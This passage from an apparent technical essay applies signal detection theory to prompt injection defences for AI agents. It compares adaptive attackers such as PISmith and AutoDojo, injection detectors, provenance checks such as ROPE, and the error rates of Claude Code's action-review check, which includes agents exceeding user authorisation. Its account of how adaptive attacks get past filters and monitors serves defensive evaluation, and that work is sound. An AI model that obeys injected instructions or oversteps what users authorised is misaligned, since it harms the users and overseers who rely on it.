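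The attack cases most like the request to do whatever Priya needs are those in which the user told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved content. There were 36 of these on gpt-oss-20b, and CounterSteer reduced successful attacks in them from 29 to 14. In the other 141 cases, it reduced successful attacks from 55 to none. This is encouraging because the model remained more willing to follow instructions from a source the user had told it to follow. But it followed them less often than before, so it could also ignore legitimate instructions in an email. Separate completion rates for benign tasks of this kind would show whether the agent still moves Priya's meeting.

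### Temperature as a threshold

In Cacioli's experiment, raising the temperature increased both the criterion and the AUC. The criterion moved from about −2.9 at the lowest temperature to as high as −1.4 at the highest. Before collecting any data, Cacioli had predicted that temperature would shift the criterion but leave the AUC unchanged to within 0.016. The AUC rose by at least four times that margin. Temperature had seemed a good candidate for changing only the threshold, because it rescales the probabilities of the next token without changing the calculation that produced them.

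The rise occurred because a higher temperature spread out the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. It does not mean that the models knew more. In an experiment on people, a researcher can change the reward for saying yes while showing everyone the same picture, but changing a model's temperature also changes the answer that the model writes and then judges.

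Cacioli also prompted two models to be conservative, which moved the criterion by only 0.01 to 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, the reverse of what Gupta and Tanwisuth found for refusals. This was an exploratory test on factual questions with small models, so it doesn't overturn the larger study. Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 8B before and after instruction training also went against the expected pattern. The criterion differed by 0.48 and sensitivity by only about 0.06, so the training acted mainly on bias.

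A developer who adds a warning to a system prompt needs to measure both error rates again, just as after training. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran Gemma 4 31B at a temperature of 0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.0, so part of the difference in d′ between the models could come from temperature.

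## Tests against attackers who adapt

An attacker whose email fails can rewrite it and send it again. Most of the tests described so far used attacks fixed in advance, so the hijack curve in the signal detection model didn't move. An adaptive attacker searches for text that the model scores as less suspicious, which moves that curve towards the legitimate one. This lowers the hit rate, but the false-alarm rate doesn't change because Priya's email and the model's cut-off stay the same.

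Sensitivity therefore depends on both the model and the attack. Suppose a model resists 98% of a fixed set of attacks and 5% of legitimate emails, which gives a d′ of 3.7. If a persistent attacker cuts the share of attacks resisted to 4%, d′ drops to −0.1, and the model resists attacks slightly less often than legitimate emails. The criterion, c, rises from −0.2 to 1.7, as if the model had become far less inclined to resist, although the model is unchanged. A d′ from a fixed test set is at best an upper estimate, because an adaptive attacker who finds nothing better can still use the fixed attacks.

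The hit rates in this example come from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports that 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, Meta's released version of SecAlign. The researchers tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using several automated attackers and a competition with more than 500 people. Attack success exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced them had mostly reported rates near zero. Against two prompt defences, one that marks trusted text and one that repeats the user's request, attack success rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

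Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. They also gave the attackers large computing budgets, to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller when the attacker is more limited. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences on a small Qwen model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

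Newer models resist many of the older attacks. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks people had written for one public competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, then tested Gemini and several open models with a stronger automated attacker. The attacker could reliably hijack even models that had seemed robust, and every model's resistance fell significantly when the attacker became more capable. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising that the action was dangerous.

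### Many attempts at the same target

The chance of at least one miss grows with repeated attempts, as it does with the number of pages in a long task. If attempts are independent, a 1% miss rate gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.05%.

The next table shows how many false alarms a developer would have to accept to keep the attacker's overall chance of success at 5%, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

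| Attempts | Allowed miss rate | False alarms if d′ = 2 | If d′ = 3 | If d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 36% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 71% | 33% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 90% | 61% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 97% | 81% | 45% |

However, attempts are seldom independent. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenAI's GPT-5-nano in AgentDojo's simulated office, banking and travel tasks. A single attempt succeeded 24% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded in 94% of cases, but only 38% of cases had a success. Some cases were easy to attack and others resisted all ten attempts, so the 24% average exaggerated how much repetition would help.

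Attackers can also learn from earlier attempts and improve later ones, in which case treating the attempts as independent understates their chances. Testers can reliably find the success rate after 100 attempts only by letting an attacker make all 100.

### PISmith and AutoDojo

PISmith is an attacking model that learns from whether its attempts succeed. Yin and colleagues trained it on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then tested it on 13 benchmarks covering question answering, document retrieval and long texts. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, two kinds of fixed attack succeeded 4% and 7% of the time on average. PISmith succeeded 87% of the time with one attempt and almost always with ten.

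They then tested seven other defences on a small Qwen model and measured how well each system did its tasks when not under attack. None was both robust and useful. The defences that preserved performance were easy to break, and those that resisted PISmith better made the system much worse at ordinary tasks, because they blocked harmless text along with attacks. Systems with low sensitivity and different thresholds would be expected to behave this way. These defences were tested on only one small model, though, and a larger one might have done better.

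The attacker's training made a large difference too. The last column of this table gives the fall in d′ for GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo. The hit rates are enough to calculate it, since the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the attacker.

| Attack | Success with one attempt | Success with ten | Fall in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | At most 2% | – | – |
| PISmith, trained on office tasks | 24% | 38% | At least 1.3 |
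| PISmith, trained on more varied tasks | 52% | 75% | At least 2.1 |

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that needs fewer resources, since it revises each attack only six times and sees only which attacks succeed. They ran it against ten defences on five models, and also measured how many tasks each defended agent completed when it was not under attack. The results below are for three filters that screen text before a GPT-4o-mini agent reads it.

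| Filter | Fixed attacks that succeeded | AutoDojo attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced clean-task completion by a quarter to a half on every model. A developer who saw only the fixed-attack results might have accepted that loss in exchange for near-perfect security.

A low attack success rate can also come from the underlying model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence would have looked excellent. AutoDojo, an adaptive attack, sometimes did worse than the fixed attack against weak defences, because Ma and colleagues required it to produce something new. A developer should therefore judge a defence by the most successful attack, whether fixed or adaptive.

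Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request let outside text determine the action, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. AutoDojo got past PIGuard in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. The test included only six AgentDojo tasks of this kind, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the direction makes sense. When a user asks the assistant to do whatever Priya needs, the assistant has reason to expect instructions in email, so an attacker's instruction is less out of place.

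### When attackers respond to the threshold

The β* rule for choosing a threshold takes the base rate of attacks as given, just as a doctor takes the prevalence of a disease as given. But attackers can decide whether an attack is worth making, so the base rate may depend on the threshold.

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, model this choice for a company with an intrusion detector. An intruder gains G if undetected and G − L if caught, where L is the penalty. If the company investigates every alarm and nothing else, the chance of getting caught is the detector's hit rate, H. An intruder then gains on average only when H is below G/L, and they prove that the best hit rate for the company is exactly G/L. With a gain of 8 and a penalty of 10, for example, the company should aim to detect 80% of intrusions. A higher rate would cost more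 in false alarms than it was worth.

A detector with a hit rate below G/L makes the company worse off than having none. Staff have less reason to check people who set off no alarm, so intrusions increase until checking those people becomes worthwhile again.

This deterrence depends on the penalty. In the same model, a firewall that only blocks outsiders doesn't discourage them, because they lose nothing by failing. Prompt injection is usually closer to the firewall case, since a stranger whose email the assistant ignores can send another. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu also leave out the possibility that attackers move to easier targets. Such moves would make a strict defence more valuable to the company that adopts it.

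The β* rule can be extended to include the attackers' response. Let a(H) be the number of attacks per legitimate email when the hit rate is H. With M and F as the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the total cost per legitimate email is:

a(H) × (1 − H) × M + FA × F

Minimising this along the ROC curve gives a best threshold of:

β = F / (M × [a − a′(1 − H)])

Here a′ is the change in a as H rises. If attackers don't respond, a′ is zero and the formula reduces to β*. If a higher hit rate discourages them, a′ is negative and the best threshold is stricter. In the earlier example with a d′ of 3, one attack per 1,000 emails and a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, β* was about 10 and the best hit rate was 77%. If each extra percentage point of hits also reduced attacks by 2%, β would be about 7 and the best hit rate would be 80%.

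But attackers might instead keep trying until they succeed a certain number of times. Then a is proportional to 1/(1 − H), the term in square brackets is zero, and the formula has no finite answer. Every increase in strictness adds false alarms without reducing the number of successful hijacks. Real attackers probably fall between these cases, because even automated attempts take some time and money.

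Recalculating β* from recent attack rates can also mislead. If a strict threshold drives attackers away, the lower attack rate seems to justify relaxing the threshold, and the attackers may return. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) found in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* that companies usually had lower costs if they used game theory to predict how attackers would respond. But this requires estimating the attackers' gains and penalties, which is harder than estimating an attack rate.

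van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, replied to a later version of this argument that ordinary decision analysis often works just as well. When the attacker moves second and has one best response, the defender can put that response into the probabilities before choosing a threshold. For β*, this means using the attack rate expected after the threshold is in place. The calculation is harder when both sides move at once and vary their behaviour unpredictably, because neither can work out a best choice in a single pass.

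### Whether a stricter threshold is worth it

Many attackers are not persistent, and a stricter threshold stops more of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. A stricter threshold can also help against a persistent attacker, who may run out of time before succeeding. Cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from 63% to about 10%.

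Some direct evidence suggests that strictness helps against adaptive attacks. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a detector on reworded attacks and varied the strength of this training. Stronger training considerably reduced the success of adaptive attacks, but the agent did somewhat worse on its ordinary tasks. The rewording was much simpler than the attacks used in the test, so the benefit extended to attacks the detector hadn't seen.

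As attacks become more like ordinary text, each further gain in hits brings more false alarms. If an attacker could make attacks indistinguishable from ordinary text, each one-point increase in the hit rate would raise the false-alarm rate by one point. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors couldn't flag many of the successful attacks without flagging far more legitimate text.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, suggests that further gains in security require increasingly many false refusals. For each percentage point of harmless requests refused, a simple reminder reduced attack success by 11.7 points, marking the input reduced it by 6.3, and a layered defence reduced it by 2.9. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the layered defence would be worth using only if missing an attack were at least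 about 340 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. For the reminder, the figure is about 85. The reductions are averages measured from the undefended model, so the last few points of security require more false refusals than these figures suggest.

Better training may avoid much of this tradeoff by raising sensitivity. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed how SecAlign trains a model. Ordinary DPO discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, including its insecure response to an injection. SecPO instead compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on the same text without the injection. They also trained on much stronger attacks, each chosen from up to 240 candidates. After 800 attempts per task on AgentDojo, attackers had succeeded in 8.8% of cases against SecPO, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The SecPO model showed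 no noticeable loss on nine tests of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics.

That is strong evidence of better resistance under a large attack budget, but it doesn't cover Priya's email. Chen and colleagues define the problem as one where the model should never follow instructions in untrusted data, and they exclude cases where it needs to follow instructions that fit the user's request. A model could do well on all their tests and still be unable to move the meeting unless the software around it had marked her email as trusted.

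### Checking where an action came from

Developers can also use defenses that don't depend on how suspicious a text looks. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks where the details of an agent's actions, such as the recipient of an email or payment, came from. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model decides which sources may supply each sensitive detail, using only the user's request and trusted account information. These sources can include the request itself, the user's protected records, and a sender the user named whose identity the email service has verified. Ordinary software then checks each action against these rules.

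If the user asks the assistant to do what Priya needs, ROPE can accept details from her verified address. The stranger's outside address appears only in the stranger's email, so ROPE would block sending the tax documents there. Rewording the email can influence what the agent tries to do, but it can't change whether ROPE accepts that address.

The AgentDyn benchmark includes many tasks that require following helpful outside instructions. On this benchmark, fixed attacks against four models protected by ROPE succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, and AutoDojo's adaptive attacks did hardly any better. By contrast, AutoDojo raised attack success from 7.1% to 28.5% on one model protected by DRIFT, which uses a language model to judge whether actions fit the user's task. Without attacks, agents protected by ROPE completed up to 84% as many tasks as an undefended agent.

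An experiment with GPT-4o-mini suggests that ROPE improves discrimination and doesn't merely set a strict threshold.

| Rule for sensitive details | Attack success | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| Accept only what is in the user's request | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Accept anything the agent has found | 30.6% | 35.0% |
| Fixed default for each kind of detail | 0.0% | 25.0% |
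| ROPE, with rules chosen for each request | 0.3% | 36.7% |

ROPE is nearly as secure as the strictest rule and completes twice as many tasks. Its completion rate is still ten percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, using ROPE instead of no defense is worthwhile when a hijack is at least about 200 times as bad as an unfinished task.

Checking origins doesn't help with the remaining errors. Of 51 successful attacks across all the tests, 23 did their harm in the agent's reply to the user and 21 put harmful content in a message to a legitimate recipient. In the other 7, the user had relied entirely on text an attacker could write for a sensitive detail. False alarms had a similar cause. In one clean task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment,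 just as it would have refused one to an attacker's account.

ROPE also needs reliable information about who wrote what, and a capable model to choose the rules. When cheaper models chose the rules, GPT-4o-mini completed only 20% to 23% of clean tasks, and attack success rose to between 1.6% and 5.8%.

Defenses that limit an agent's actions also need strong tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, with a single handwritten adaptive attack. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. But AutoDojo later succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, and in more than 12% on AgentDyn with two models.

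### Reporting the results

Because sensitivity depends on the attack, a developer should report a separate hit rate for each type of attack, at several attempt limits, such as 1, 10 and 100. Averaging the rates across attack types would hide an attack that works. The benign tests have to run on the same system, with the same prompts, filters and thresholds. Otherwise a developer could combine the hit rate of a strict configuration with the false-alarm rate of a lenient one, and report a d′ that neither configuration achieves.

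Developers should calculate the d′ for each attack from the success rate of a single attempt, because the false-alarm rate is also per email. A success rate after 100 attempts describes a whole campaign, so using it would compare campaigns with single emails. Campaign results are still useful, but developers should report them separately.

An attacker's query budget should include the queries it made during training. PISmith makes its single attempt after querying the defended model many times in training, so that attempt isn't comparable to a stranger's first email. A report should include the total number of queries, what the attacker learned from each one, how much it knew about the defence, and which model or people carried out the attack.

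Dhouib and colleagues found that PISmith learns nothing if none of its early attempts succeed, so a failed attack also needs a control. Running the same attacker on the undefended model would show whether it works at all in that setting, and how much of the resistance comes from the defence.

For an email assistant, the benign half of the test should include the kind of request that adaptive attackers exploit most, where someone else's text determines what the assistant does. For example, a developer could give the attacker 100 attempts to hijack an assistant that has been asked to do what Priya needs, then run the same assistant on many inboxes with no attack and count how often it fails to move her meeting.

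## Injection detectors, on benchmarks and in deployed products

A developer can also screen what the assistant reads instead of changing its training. An injection detector is a separate classifier that gives each incoming text a score. When the score passes a cut-off, ordinary software blocks the text or warns the assistant. The score makes the detector's whole ROC curve easy to measure, and the developer can move the cut-off without retraining the assistant or rewriting its prompt.

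Many detectors get less information than the assistant does. They process the text of Priya's email without the user's request, so they have no evidence that the user asked for her instructions to be followed. How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a detector responds to suspicious text by adding a warning that tells the assistant to stick to what the user asked for, rather than blocking the text, so a false alarm does much less harm than a lost document.

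### Hit rates at very low false-alarm rates

Jacob and colleagues built the detector PromptShield by training Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks. The benign examples included ordinary chatbot questions and requests from applications. The table gives the share of attacks PromptShield caught at four false-alarm rates, with the d′ that each pair of rates implies.

| False alarms | Hits | d′ |
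|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 3.95 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 3.74 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 3.48 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 3.23 |

d′ rises by 0.7 across the rows as the detector flags more texts. It would stay constant if scores were equally spread among attacks and legitimate texts, but the four points fit a slope of roughly 1.7, meaning that scores vary more among legitimate texts. With a slope this high, moving the cut-off alone can look like a large gain in sensitivity. An assistant's curve may have a different shape. The bottom row also depends on very few errors, at most about 12, which is 0.05% of the roughly 24,000 test items if all of them were benign.

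These hit rates are also somewhat optimistic. Jacob and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the test data, though they recommend that others use separate validation data. They left out attacks that use automated search to find the most effective wording.

PromptShield has an AUC of 0.998 but misses half the attacks at the lowest false-alarm rate. AUC was also misleading for ranking older detectors. Meta's PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at 1% false alarms it caught 12.8% of attacks, while InjecGuard caught 20.4%. At 0.1% false alarms, PromptGuard was ahead again, catching 9.4% to InjecGuard's 6.6%. At its default cut-off of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks with 2.9% false alarms. Reducing false alarms to 1% required raising the cut-off to 0.99988. Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at 1% false alarms on Meta's own test.

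Newer detectors often use a general-purpose language model as the judge. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes one that compares each action an agent proposes, and each result it gets back, with what the user asked for. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 98.6% of bad cases with its default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 99.8% with GPT-5. The test had only 500 benign cases, so 1% is five false alarms, and the test is too small to measure how the detector would do at 0.1%. Some of the bad cases were blatant. In one, the user asks for a half-hour meeting and the agent looks up their bank accounts as well. The median check takes 1.5 seconds with the default model and 4 seconds with GPT-5, which delays legitimate actions too.

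The smallest model in the test, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUC of 0.943 but caught no bad cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its precision figures imply that it caught 80% of them at a rate of about 1.5%, so it had no usable cut-off between those two points. A likely reason is that the model gave many cases, good and bad, the same top score. Developers who need fine control over the threshold should check how many distinct scores a detector produces.

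### Cut-offs that fail on new data

A detector's owner has to choose its cut-off before seeing the text it will screen. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a range of detectors on 694 examples, chose each one's cut-off on another 149, and then tested the detectors on three other collections without changing the cut-offs. Only 41 of the 149 examples were benign, so a single false alarm meant a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, and the set was too small to find a cut-off for a 1% rate.

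Which detector did best depended on the test collection and the measure. On a collection that paired injections with harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, a simple model that counts words and word pairs had the best overall balance of errors, ahead of much larger neural classifiers. Adding flags for explicit attack phrases slightly improved this model on text like its training data, but on the collection with harmless look-alikes, they cut the share of injections it caught at a 5% false alarm rate from 54% to 5%.

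LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf product, caught none of the attacks in that collection at a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.3% of them at 5%. On a more conventional set of injections, it caught more at those rates than any detector Akinrele and Gowda compared it with. DeBERTa, a neural classifier, caught an average of 60% of attacks on the look-alikes at a 5% false-alarm rate, but its results varied widely with the training sample, with a standard deviation of 37 points across three random samples of the same training data.

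All these hit rates assume a cut-off set to give 5% false alarms on the new collection. In deployment, the operator has only the old cut-off, which may give a quite different false-alarm rate.

The independent researcher who trained Mistral-Nemo to resist injections also compared 13 detectors on three sets of indirect injections. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 ranked cases fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.73, but flagged nothing at a cut-off of 0.5. Two other detectors flagged everything and still scored 0.67 on F1, a common measure that combines precision and hit rate, because half the cases were attacks.

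Moving the cut-off would make Prompt-Guard-2 raise alarms, but it would still miss most injections if false alarms were kept low. Its AUC of 0.73 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, which under the equal-spread assumption means it would catch 7% of injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. General language models used as judges did well on all three sets. A small detector that the researcher trained had an AUC of 0.99 on text from its own source but 0.43 on one of the other sets, which is worse than guessing.

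### Blocking injections that would have failed

Blocking a text that contains an injection is a mistake if the assistant would have ignored the injection and completed its task, even though the detector identified the injection correctly. *BASIS* (2026) counts such blocks as errors. Its measure, FPR-S, is the share of injected inputs that the defence rejects, counting only inputs the assistant would have handled correctly.

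The BASIS defence is designed to predict which injections will work. While the assistant reads its input, BASIS measures how each of the assistant's attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) divides its attention between the developer's instruction and the data. One simple classifier uses these measurements to estimate whether an injection is present, and a second estimates whether the assistant will obey it. BASIS blocks the input only if both estimates exceed their cut-offs.

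The experiments on sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B used six versions of the developer's instruction and 500 injected inputs for each. With the most basic version, 322 of the 500 injections were harmless because they would have failed anyway. With the two strongest, all 500 would have failed, so a defence that blocked every injection would have stopped 500 jobs and prevented no hijacks. Defences that only detect injections rejected 86% to 100% of the harmless ones. BASIS rejected 0% to 12% of them, and at most 3.8% of all attacks got past it and worked. It did worse on translation, rejecting an average of 31% of harmless injections across six models.

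This way of counting is reasonable, since such a block harms the user as much as blocking a clean page would. Blocking every detected injection also lets anyone who can write on a page stop assistants from using that page, even if the attack is too weak to do anything else.

However, whether an attack "would have failed" is a prediction. The labels in BASIS come from one run of each input, while a deployed assistant might resist an injection on one run and obey it on the next. Attackers can also target the prediction. When attackers with access to the scores optimised their text against the second classifier, the share of attempts that succeeded and got past the defence rose from 0.6% to 24%. A failed attempt may also be a reason to distrust everything else from the same sender. Finally, FPR-S depends on the assistant, so a detector's score changes when the owner upgrades the assistant's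 model.

Suppose a text has probability α of containing an injection, and the assistant would obey that injection with probability s. If an alarm discards the whole task, letting the text through has an expected loss of αsM, where M is the loss from a hijack, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − αs)F, where F is the loss from discarding a task. The threshold rule that minimises expected loss is unchanged except that αs replaces α. Even if the text certainly contains an injection (α = 1), blocking an attack with a 1% chance of working is worthwhile only if a hijack is more than 99 times as bad as a lost task.

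So FPR-S is a sensible measure of what is lost through blocking, but not of how well a detector recognises injections. Scoring each piece of text separately, such as each message in an inbox, avoids this confusion, because blocking a whole page for one injected line then counts as a hit on that line and a false alarm on the rest.

### How common injections are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.2 billion pages, half of a public web archive from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. More than half of the phrase matches were false positives, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

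At that base rate, PromptShield set to a 0.1% false alarm rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million pages and catch five injections, so about one alarm in 200 would be real.

Few of the injections resembled the stranger's email. The most common template, across this archive and two smaller sources, was an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, which followed the injections at most 8% of the time, with the highest rate among smaller models reading plain text. When the page kept its original markup, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

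Google searched the same archive and reported in April 2026 that most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were attempts to make the agent steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Google repeated the search on several monthly versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count, so the growth doesn't provide a base rate.

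The rate of 8 per million is probably too low for malicious text in general and may be far off for any one product. Both searches began with known phrases, so they would miss an injection written like ordinary office mail. The archive also leaves out email and most social media. Agents don't visit pages at random, and the injections were concentrated on a small number of sites, one of which had 2,180. A company would have to measure the base rate for its own assistant on its own traffic.

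### Attack success in system cards

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report of the model's safety results, Anthropic describes resistance to prompt injection as the area of agent safety that improved most. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

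OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on the model's Sol version succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77% of the time. The two companies used different attackers and scenarios, so these figures don't show which model is safer.

An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

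All these figures are miss rates, so they don't show how often the models ignored legitimate instructions. OpenAI's September overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is also better at not refusing harmless ones. But these requests come from users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model follows legitimate instructions in an email.

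A test that Anthropic commissioned also didn't measure how many legitimate actions would be blocked by the automated checks that review agents' actions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Without a check, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models. Nearly all of Claude's protection therefore came from the models, and the test could hardly measure what Anthropic's check added. Since there were only 72 distinct scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed against Claude in auto mode.

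### A published pair of error rates

Anthropic has published both error rates for the check itself. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the web pages or files that might contain an injection. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage produces written reasoning before the final decision.

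| | Benign actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The second comes from 52 actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. These were mostly due to overeagerness, but the check is also meant to stop a hijacked agent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

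The second stage did more than relax the threshold, because it also raised d′ from 2.9 to 3.6. Under the equal-spread assumption, changing only the threshold would have given a hit rate of about 59% at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but the actual hit rate was 83%. With a slope of 0.6, the predicted hit rate would be 77%, and its difference from 83% is too small to trust with 52 cases.

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much worse it is to miss one than to block a benign action. Anthropic's posts don't give the share of actions that are dangerous, so suppose it is one in 1,000. A blocked benign action usually leads to one retry, which we count as one unit of harm. The next table shows the total harm per 1,000 benign actions if a missed dangerous action is as bad as 100 or 1,000 retries.

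| | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 1,000 |
| First stage only | 92 | 151 |
| Both stages | 21 | 174 |

The full check is much better in the first case, and the first stage alone is slightly better in the second. The two are equally good when a miss is about 780 times as bad as a retry, or about 2,100 times as bad using the miss rates for synthetic data theft. A force-push that destroys a colleague's work could easily be more than 780 times as bad as a retry, which seems to favour the first stage alone. But with its 8.5% false alarm rate, an agent would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks after about 235 benign actions and go back to asking the user. A false alarm would then be much worse than one retry.

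Harder cases give much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested Claude Code on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits of what they had authorised were not. The system stopped 27 of 142 dangerous actions (19.0%) and 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%), according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* These figures give a d′ of about zero, which means the system didn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. Part of the reason is that Claude Code doesn't check edits to files inside the project, so some dangerous actions never reached the classifier. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous, so the result doesn't represent typical use.

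Anthropic later strengthened the check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because the check now gets more information, such as whether a code repository is public. That information could well help it distinguish attacks from harmless cases, but Anthropic doesn't give a new false-alarm rate, so the check may also have become more likely to flag harmless cases.

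### What users and sessions reveal

Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 post, and 97% according to its August post. These rates alone don't show that people are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous action, a user who never made a mistake would approve 99.9%. The experiment with paid testers is much better evidence, because it used commands that everyone should have refused. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check would have allowed.

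As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. For those users, even a check that misses 17% of dangerous actions is an improvement, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing people down. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of a block even if none of the actions were dangerous. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

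### Letting the customer choose

Some products let the customer set the threshold. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a service that scores each prompt sent to a customer's AI application from 1 to 99, with lower scores being more suspicious. Cloudflare suggests blocking scores below 50, 30 or 20. A cut-off of 50 blocks the most attacks but also the most legitimate prompts, 30 suits most applications, and 20 blocks only the clearest cases. A customer can also challenge a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it, or block it only when a second score suggests that the sender is a bot.

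This lets a bank and a fiction-writing service use the same detector with different cut-offs, since missed attacks and false alarms would harm them differently. Cloudflare's documentation doesn't give hit or false-alarm rates for the three cut-offs, so the customer has to measure those rates. Cloudflare recommends starting with a rule that logs prompts scoring below 40 without blocking them, then reading the logged prompts. If many are legitimate, the customer should lower the cut-off, and if attacks are getting through, raise it.

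The log is useful for finding false alarms but poor for finding misses, because an attack that scores 60 is never logged. A customer who adjusts the cut-off using only the log will see many more reasons to block less than to block more.

### Attacks that no one noticed

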